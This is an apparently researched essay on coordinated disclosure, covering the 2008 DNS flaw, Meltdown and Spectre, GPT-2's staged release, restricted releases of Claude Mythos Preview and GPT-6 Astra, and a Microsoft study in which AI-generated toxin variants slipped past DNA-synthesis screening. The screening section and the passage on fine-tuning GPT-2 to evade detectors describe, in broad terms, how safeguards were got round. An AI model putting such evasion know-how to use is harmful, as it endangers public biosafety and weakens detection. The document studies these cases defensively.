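CERT/CC then had to find everybody else who had written DNS software. It contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds, first with a survey to identify them that gave no details, then with the technical description and the timetable. The notification dates in CERT/CC's public note run from 21 April, for companies such as Hewlett-Packard, to 6 June, for the volunteers behind Gentoo Linux, who had only about a month to prepare.

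Secrecy also made the engineering harder. Nominum's software served about 40% of American broadband, but the company's head of engineering told only three colleagues about the flaw, and they had to change the software's basic behaviour without the usual testing. Some vendors misjudged their exposure. Force10 Networks, which CERT/CC had notified in April, first declared its products unaffected and later had to correct the statement.

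Every added insider may leak the secret. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of keeping it would be about 85% with sixteen people and only 22% with 150. Yet the vendors kept it until the release. An early leak would have exposed their own products and customers, so each vendor's risk of leaking was presumably far below 1%. Faber concluded that the long period of private work had added little risk.

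### A patch that concealed its purpose

In a 9 July post, published on CircleID as *An Astonishing Collaboration*, Kaminsky called the patch a "sledgehammer, by design". A blunt fix can block a whole class of attacks without revealing which one prompted it. Random ports also helped against poisoning methods that researchers had published in 2002 and 2007, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein had recommended them years before. Anyone who compared the old and new code would learn that guessing had become a more urgent problem, but not why.

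A narrower proposal would have changed a single character of code to stop a resolver from replacing a name server's stored address before it expired. That change would have revealed Kaminsky's trick, but he rejected it for another reason. It would also have delayed legitimate changes, by 95 hours in Google's case, and he thought no operator would accept the risk of such an outage. He also counted about fifteen variants of the attack, and random ports made all of them harder.

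Kaminsky encouraged other researchers to investigate but asked them not to speculate in public for about thirty days. Anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately could join him on stage at Defcon, another Las Vegas conference. The first outsider did so in about two days. The patch's design therefore hid the flaw from a determined expert only briefly, and for most of the next two weeks, keeping the flaw secret depended on whoever had worked it out staying quiet.

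### "Trust Dan"

Many specialists doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. In *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, Bellovin (2008) pointed out that Vixie had described the basic weakness in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". Others suspected that Kaminsky wanted publicity for a conference talk, and a group of researchers later gave him a mock award for the most overhyped bug. His reputation had helped him reach vendors quickly. A reader commenting on *The man who changed Internet security* (Vamosi, 2008) said that an unknown researcher could never have got a meeting with Cisco or Microsoft in a few days. Kaminsky replied that vendors had become good at responding, and offered to help anyone who found something serious.

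Network operators had a more practical complaint. Internet providers learned of the problem on release day, when their suppliers urged them to install a patch but refused to say why. Changing a core system can cause an outage, and this patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls. On the Dailydave mailing list, Richard Bejtlich (2008) wrote that advisers could not just tell their executives to "trust Dan", because they had to weigh costs against benefits. Vixie (2008) asked him whether he would have preferred full publication on the first day, which would have given attackers the method before anyone could patch.

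That reply is a good argument against immediate publication, but it does not help an administrator who has to justify spending money. After the details came out, Kaminsky acknowledged in an interview, quoted in Boing Boing's *Kaminsky on the net-shaking DNS bug* (2008), that some people had told him they wanted to patch but could not get the resources without knowing what the bug was. He had already conceded to Vamosi that he should have told more people beforehand.

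On 9 July Kaminsky tried to win over his critics by explaining the flaw in confidence to the security specialists Rich Mogull, Dino Dai Zovi and Thomas Ptacek. Ptacek and Dai Zovi had doubted him publicly, and both changed their minds. Their endorsements gave other people evidence that did not depend on Kaminsky's word, but three more people now knew the details of the flaw.

### The leak

The German researcher Halvar Flake approved of almost everything about the disclosure except the request for silence. In Flake (2008), *DNS Speculation*, he argued that silence gave nobody extra time and misled the public about the danger. On 21 July, after reading some introductory material, he published a guess at the flaw and invited corrections.

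Ptacek's company, Matasano Security, had already written a full explanation to publish alongside Kaminsky's talk, and the finished draft was on a publishing system where one mistaken click could publish it. It appeared on the company's blog that day and confirmed that Flake was more or less right. Matasano soon removed it, but others had copied it. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, first suspected self-promotion but concluded that somebody had posted the draft by mistake. The vendors had kept the secret for months, but the leak came from a firm that had known it for twelve days and had no DNS product to fix.

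Working attack code appeared on 23 July. Confirmation came a week later that attackers had poisoned an AT&T server in Texas, redirecting Google users to a copy of the site filled with the attackers' advertisements. According to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the attack also affected the developer of the first published exploit.

Faber measured how many machines were still sending questions from a fixed port. Among home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. Among servers, it began at 62%, fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and then by eight points a week. At that pace, roughly 45% of the servers he monitored were still vulnerable when the details leaked. After a month, about 25% were. Some firewalls and routers undid the repair by replacing the random ports with predictable ones.

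At his talk on 6 August, Kaminsky estimated that 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable and said that 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched. *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* (Kaminsky, 2009) reported that about 66% of servers were eventually patched, compared with the 50% he would have expected after a full year. The common date and the publicity probably helped, though there was no comparable flaw to serve as a control.

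If missing details had been the main obstacle to patching servers, the pace should have increased after the leak on 21 July, but Faber reported that it stayed steady. He thought the planned thirty days would have been enough and that the leak allowed attacks before the rollout was complete. He worked for the organisation that had coordinated the response, but his measurements support him on the timing.

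### Meltdown and Spectre

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre posed a similar problem on a larger scale. When a processor runs the wrong instructions ahead of time, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use precise timing to infer passwords or other secrets from them. Google's Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, an embargo about twice as long as the 111 days between the first DNS notifications and the patches. Chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to prepare fixes.

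Linux developers write most of their code in public, so they could not hide the repair until release day. They presented the main defence against Meltdown as an improvement to an existing protection, much as Kaminsky's group had used an old recommendation as cover. But outsiders noticed that the developers were hurrying through a change that made computers slower. In late December an AMD engineer came close to describing the flaw when he explained publicly that his company's chips did not need the change because they did not allow a certain kind of early memory access. The technology site The Register reported on the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early. Teams at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus had meanwhile found Meltdown independently.

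The complaints about exclusion were more serious than in 2008. CERT/CC had told FreeBSD, a volunteer operating system project, about the DNS flaw nine weeks before release. FreeBSD learned of the processor flaws only in late December 2017, and smaller cloud companies found out from the news. American officials had attended the 2008 meeting, but Intel did not inform US-CERT, the government's emergency response team, before the story broke. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some large customers, including Chinese companies, before the story broke, and American legislators objected that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws before their own did.

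CERT/CC was also left out. Its first public notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon revised the notice to recommend installing updates instead. In 2008 CERT/CC had been among the first to know and had spent weeks looking for vendors that the original group had missed. In 2017 the chip makers decided whom to tell, and a company's chance of an early warning depended largely on its business with them.

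## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release of a language model

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, began releasing a language model called GPT-2 in stages. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and can write whole paragraphs by repeating the prediction. GPT-2 wrote more convincingly than earlier models, and OpenAI spread its release over nine months because it feared misuse. Later models far surpass GPT-2, but it was the first language model that a laboratory released in stages for safety reasons, and its release started a debate about how to release more capable ones.

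### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on 8 million web pages. The training produced 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file containing them can run the model. OpenAI withheld that file, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a smaller version of the model with 124 million parameters.

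OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the staged release an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. People already did these things by hand, and GPT-2 might make them cheaper. But the model was unreliable. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

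OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It expected that delaying the release would limit who did so first and give the field time for discussion. It said it was unsure of the decision and promised to discuss it again in six months.

GPT-2's staged release only loosely resembled a software embargo. Kaminsky kept quiet about the DNS flaw while vendors wrote a patch, so his silence had a clear purpose and an end date, but no patch could protect readers from fake text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the delay in releasing GPT-2 as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It is hard to say when any of those tasks is finished.

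### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI began calling this approach "staged release" and said it would let people assess each model before the next appeared. Larger models tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI used size as a rough guide to the risk of misuse. The final release came on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
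|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI let outside partners study the larger models before releasing them to the public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The template contract limited a partner to approved internal research and required a progress report every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before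 submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but it decided what was unsafe.

When a company chooses which researchers get early access to its model, those researchers depend on the company they are examining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that a neutral body choose them instead, so that researchers would not fear losing access after reporting something unflattering.

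### What the delay revealed

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person first picked out the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged these samples credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

In a later experiment, OpenAI removed the human editor. It generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the opening sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined score, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Only the first increase was statistically significant. One reader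 objected that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that a machine had written any of the stories.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the larger one. Staged release should work this way, with evidence from one step informing the next. But the experiment covered a single news item, and because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, the comparison measured only the risk that the larger model would add. A developer who always compares a new model with the last one released can reach a dangerous capability through a series of small increases.

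Detecting generated text proved difficult. OpenAI's first detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November, a detector built on another language model, RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use might need 99.9% accuracy or more. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-generated, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine articles, so about five out of six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

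Users could also make GPT-2's output harder to detect by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a chosen kind of text). When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model as the detector, accuracy fell to 76%. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each version produced fairly consistent propaganda. An existing detector missed most of this propaganda. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flags per hundred posts from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion.

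OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding has limited value because OpenAI could not learn from the forums what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and Solaiman and colleagues considered state-sponsored groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model. The public also had only the weaker versions for most of the nine months.

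### Two students copy the model

Jeremy Howard, of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. In it he estimated how long OpenAI's lead would last. He calculated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and he expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

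In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model by other researchers, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that they might as well release it because so many other people could build one, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text.

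Withholding the model therefore kept a comparable one from the public for about six months. OpenAI's technical advantage was shorter-lived, as by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model of the same size by June and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His *Addendum* acknowledged that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. Several people had held back, but Gokaslan and Cohen could publish without their agreement.

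Nobody coordinated between OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2, as CERT/CC does between the researchers who find software flaws and the vendors who fix them. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had mostly been unable to learn how other groups' replications were going. Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. A coordinator might have put them in touch, but could not have stopped the students from publishing.

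### Was the delay justified?

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum quoted Zachary Lipton as saying that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was. Mark Riedl complained in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub that withholding the model exaggerated its importance and prevented replication, while OpenAI got to "talk about saving the world". The announcement could serve both safety and publicity, so its text is not enough to establish OpenAI's motives. The attention had a drawback, since OpenAI believed that press coverage had prompted the forum discussions of misuse.

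Hugh Zhang argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He reasoned that people who know photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He therefore wanted more people to try GPT-2, and added that other researchers needed the model to check OpenAI's claims and build on its work. He also cited the poor quality of GPT-2's unselected samples, but later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong page and the real samples were better.

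Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes help, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. This would have given the delay a deadline like those CERT/CC and Project Zero set for vendors. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Both could be right, since public awareness may reduce the harm from each fake while easier generation increases the number of fakes.

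Howard thought that withholding GPT-2 would stop the wrong people, because a foreign government planning to influence an election could spend $100,000 on its own model, but a small organisation trying to understand or counter the propaganda could not. He also thought that release would bring misuse sooner, and said he did not know which choice was better.

OpenAI answered that it was testing a norm. It had argued in February that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work. By November others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan in order to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". That justification holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. But releasing a low-risk model in stages could show only whether the procedure of contracts, partner studies and pauses worked, not whether a delay prevents harm.

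Later events mostly supported the critics' view of GPT-2 itself. The feared wave of misuse did not appear during the nine months, and because of the students' copy, withholding the model for the last three months had little practical effect. In May 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). Looking back on the episode around the same time, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 report, warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, though he still wanted governments to monitor AI more systematically (quoted in Willison, 2024).

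OpenAI's expectation that developers would need a release procedure was better supported. Grover's creators also released their model in stages, and the company AI21 released only a small version of its text generator. These examples show that the practice spread, but not that it made anyone safer.

### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later moved to the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), she compared the ways developers had released models since 2018 and arranged them in six levels.

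| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page connected to the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| API | A connection through which other programs can use the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
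| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The second level, unlike the others, describes a process. GPT-2, for example, moved from partly closed to downloadable in nine months. At most of the other levels, a developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to approved users.

More openness helps outsiders audit and study a model, but it makes misuse harder to control. Closing a model leaves a few rich companies to decide who benefits from it. Solaiman found that developers had released language models less openly since GPT-2, especially the larger ones. Safety concerns may partly explain the change, but so may the growing number of large companies building such models. Openness can also serve a company's interests. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model that people could run at home, partly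 to discourage rivals from releasing similar ones and to make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in a 2026 lawsuit, according to Willison (2026).

Toby Shevlane's 2022 idea of "structured access" falls in the middle of this range. People use the model through an interface that the developer controls, and never receive a copy. Researchers can study the model and businesses can build on it, while the developer limits what they can do.

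### Why a developer cannot recall weights

People who download a model run it on their own computers instead of the developer's. GPT-2's largest version takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so it fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can copy it, share it and run it without contacting OpenAI. They can also fine-tune it for a new purpose or remove its safety controls. If the developer later discovers a dangerous use, it can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot find every copy or switch them off. Software vendors can offer patches that users want to install, but someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

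With hosted access, the user sends a request to the developer's server and receives only the answer. The developer can keep records, limit the number of requests, refuse certain kinds, close an account or withdraw the model. It can also start with narrow access and widen it later, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 when they released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra first to defenders. Because the developer can also narrow access again, a mistake does less harm than it would with downloadable weights.

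This control is incomplete. Approved users can share passwords or screens, and the developer cannot take back text or code the model has already produced. Outsiders can sometimes infer what a company has not published. The research group EleutherAI, for example, used OpenAI's interface to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models. The developer also loses control if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before a planned release of the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

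## A gap in DNA-synthesis screening, reported like a software flaw

Scientific data and methods are as hard to recall as model weights. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could help someone get past DNA-synthesis screening, a safeguard against biological weapons. The tools were open-source, so nobody could withdraw them. The researchers reported the problem privately to the companies that ran the screening, much as a security researcher reports a zero-day to a software vendor.

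### What DNA companies check

Proteins carry out most of the chemistry in living things. Each one is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a stretch of DNA determines their sequence. A scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA for it from a synthesis company, which ships a vial within days. Customers use the service to develop drugs, crops and industrial processes, but someone could also use it to get the DNA for a toxin or for part of a dangerous virus.

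Companies that screen therefore look at both the order and the customer. According to the review article *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the companies' software compares the ordered DNA sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known toxins and pathogens, and flags close matches for further review. Staff check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Competing companies agree on good practice through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which dates from 2010 and has more than 40 members in ten countries.

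A dangerous biological design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. This gives biology a checkpoint that computer security largely lacks, as Tessa Alexanian pointed out on a Microsoft Research podcast. She is the technical lead of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* adds that only a few providers in a few countries make complex genes, so there are few places to guard.

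The software flags sequences that resemble something already on a list of known dangers. James Diggans, who runs policy and biosecurity at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC, explained on the same podcast that AI weakens this method. Design tools can produce proteins unlike any in nature, so an unfamiliar sequence may still be harmful.

### What the study found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin. They asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the variants through their screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the software did not detect them.

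Success with one toxin might have been a fluke, so a larger team extended the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 came from viruses. The team generated more than 70,000 variants and tested four screening tools. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools".

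Many of the variants would probably not work as toxins, so the team used software to predict which were most likely to behave like the original protein and judged the screening tools mainly on those. Before the repair, performance varied widely. Wittmann recalled that some tools flagged hardly any of the likeliest variants, and eWeek reported the worst case in its headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repair the tools detected an average of 97% of the likeliest variants. Because this is an average, some tools may have detected fewer, leaving their users less protected.

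The study was computational and nobody made any of the variants, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The 97% figure depends on predictions about which ones mattered. The danger before the repair could therefore have been anywhere from slight to serious.

*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a later laboratory study by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, addressed part of this question by testing whether redesigned proteins still worked, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. It suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to make a protein that keeps its function and differs enough to escape the repaired software. That is reassuring about the repair, but it does not settle how exposed the companies were in 2023. Horvitz, Wittmann and Diggans also worked on the study, so it was not fully independent.

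### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the ricin test in a technical report dated 27 October 2023. Horvitz had wanted an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington that month. The two suppliers and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, learned of the result first. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz and Wittmann that they probably should not distribute it (The Tech, 2025). Horvitz recalled that a biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

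Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security executives how they handled zero-days, and the team organised itself like a computer emergency response team. It brought in firms that write screening software, including RTX BBN Technologies, where Jacob Beal worked on the fix. When Beal asked whom they could safely tell, the team decided there was little risk in including anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people already knew nearly enough to do harm.

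The companies updated their detection software to recognise redesigned versions of listed proteins. Wittmann said all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. These first patches were a response to ricin, and the test with 72 proteins was meant to check whether they worked more generally.

Around July 2024, after roughly ten months of confidential work, the team told the IGSC's members about the vulnerability, the details of the patch and where to get the updated software, all at the same time. DNS operators were worse off in July 2008, when they received a patch without an explanation. Diggans remembered the IGSC's members as grateful, though he chaired the group and had co-written the study.

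Ten months was a long time to leave most of the industry uninformed, given that the first patch took two weeks. Suppliers that used one of the major platforms may have received the improvement without knowing the reason. Others had no warning, so they could not have checked their own records for suspicious orders. The team justified the delay by saying it did not want to announce a weakness until it knew the repair covered more than one toxin.

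The public preprint followed in December 2024 and the Science paper on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery. Wittmann estimated that the team had spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. The engineers had finished the repairs quickly, and most of the delay came from having no accepted way to publish the evidence. With Spectre and Meltdown, the description was ready early but the repairs were slow.

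### Who may see the data

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others feared that it would help an attacker. When the team submitted a paper without the most sensitive details, Science's peer reviewers asked it to restore some of them.

The authors asked whether publishing each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, given what was already public. Much of the material would not, and the Science paper includes a good deal that the preprint had omitted. They sorted the rest into three tiers. The first holds the variant sequences, the second adds a record of which variants the screening tools caught, and the third is the software that produced the variants.

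IBBIS controls access to all three. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a researcher applies with proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said that someone without an institution can still apply by explaining why, and that IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply.

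The arrangement has no fixed end date, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it indefinitely. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer run the scheme. Horvitz believed the arrangement was the first in which a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access to manage dangerous information.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

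Journals had faced the same choice over H5N1, a strain of bird flu. It seldom infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. In 2011 two research groups reported making versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to Nature.

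In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. The board also wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in wild viruses.

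No such system existed, and nobody managed to create one in the following weeks. Someone would have had to hold the details, judge requests for them from many countries, and stop recipients from passing them on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made the task harder. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts removed.

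The board reversed its position at the end of March, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend Fouchier's. It did so partly because of the missing system, but also because the researchers had clarified their results, the board no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse, and it had seen new evidence that knowledge of the mutations could help surveillance. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

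In 2012, the journals had to choose between printing the details and denying them to nearly everyone. IBBIS gave Science a third choice, but in an easier case. The companies had already repaired their screening software, and the people who most needed the data were a small group of specialists. The influenza papers concerned the virus itself, for which there was no patch, and health officials around the world had a claim to the details. It is not yet clear that the IBBIS scheme could handle that many applicants or keep such an important secret. Few institutions would be better prepared, since a RAND working paper found that many have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous findings.

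### Objections to restriction and to openness

Scientists normally trust a result because others can check it, but the Science paper doesn't contain enough for readers to repeat the whole study. The authors respond that approved researchers can get everything they need. This works if the committee approves people who might criticise the study as readily as those who might build on it. But Alexanian co-wrote the paper and is a senior member of the body that controls the data, so a sceptic must apply to an organisation with an interest in the findings. A committee with no connection to the authors would be a better judge of applications.

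Restriction can also favour well-known institutions over scientists in poorer countries or outside universities. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) tries to address this for design tools by proposing to match access to each tool's risk and to offer tools through a supervised online interface, which would control misuse while letting more people use them. Another way to reduce the harm is to restrict very little. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science, would restrict access to only a narrow set of pathogen data and have governments reassess the limits regularly.

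Openness also has a practical advantage, because evidence persuades people to act. Alexanian recalled that scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because it contained data. Similarly, Kaminsky's critics complained in 2008 that they could not justify a costly repair on his word alone.

Full publication would still have given an attacker finished results, including a record of what the software had missed. Someone skilled enough to repeat the study in a few hours would gain little from them, so the restrictions mainly hinder people with less skill or patience. That benefit is modest, but the restrictions also do little harm if legitimate researchers really can get access.

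Another objection is that the repair will not last. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of the four repaired tools. Two performed well without further changes. The other two needed upgrades, one because it had missed too many dangerous sequences and the other because it had flagged too many harmless ones. The results suggest that the repaired tools work against the design software now in wide use. But the team warned that tools that rely on resemblance to natural proteins will fail if later software can make working proteins with very little of it. IBBIS also holds the data from this test.

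*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes a more fundamental fix: software that would predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. Until one is, the companies will have to keep finding and patching gaps. Diggans wanted the team to repeat its original study every six months, because the design tools used in it were already two years old when the paper appeared.

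### Screening rules in 2026

A patch works only at DNA companies that screen orders and install it, and in most places no law requires them to screen. Horvitz reported that companies had adopted the patches globally, but this does not help with orders placed at companies that don't screen. IFP estimated that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

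Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most screening as still voluntary and uneven. A 2024 US framework used federal research funding to get grant recipients to buy DNA only from companies that screen. It also recommended that screening software meet a stricter detection standard by October 2026. A May 2025 executive order called for wider oversight of biological research, and that autumn Diggans said the government was rewriting the framework.

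Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would make screening mandatory beyond federally funded research, require compliance checks on companies, and let the government enforce the rules. Microsoft supports the bill. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. These efforts still focus on lists of known pathogens, an approach that AI design tools are making less reliable.

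## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: models released first to defenders

IBBIS guards a fixed set of files, and the DNA companies had patched the weakness those files describe before publication. In 2026 two AI companies had to decide who could use models that keep finding new weaknesses. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software. In September, OpenAI began a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Neither company published its model's weights, so each could widen or narrow access later.

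### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its ability to break software came from its skill at coding and at working through long tasks alone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks and had written exploits for many of them with almost no human help. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and feared that some would be less careful. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It therefore said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

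Everyone with access to Claude Mythos Preview got it through Project Glasswing. The project's eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, to test compiled programs without seeing the source, and to run penetration tests (attacks staged with the system owner's permission). Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

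Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Of this support, open-source groups could use only the $4 million in donations to pay people to check reports and write fixes.

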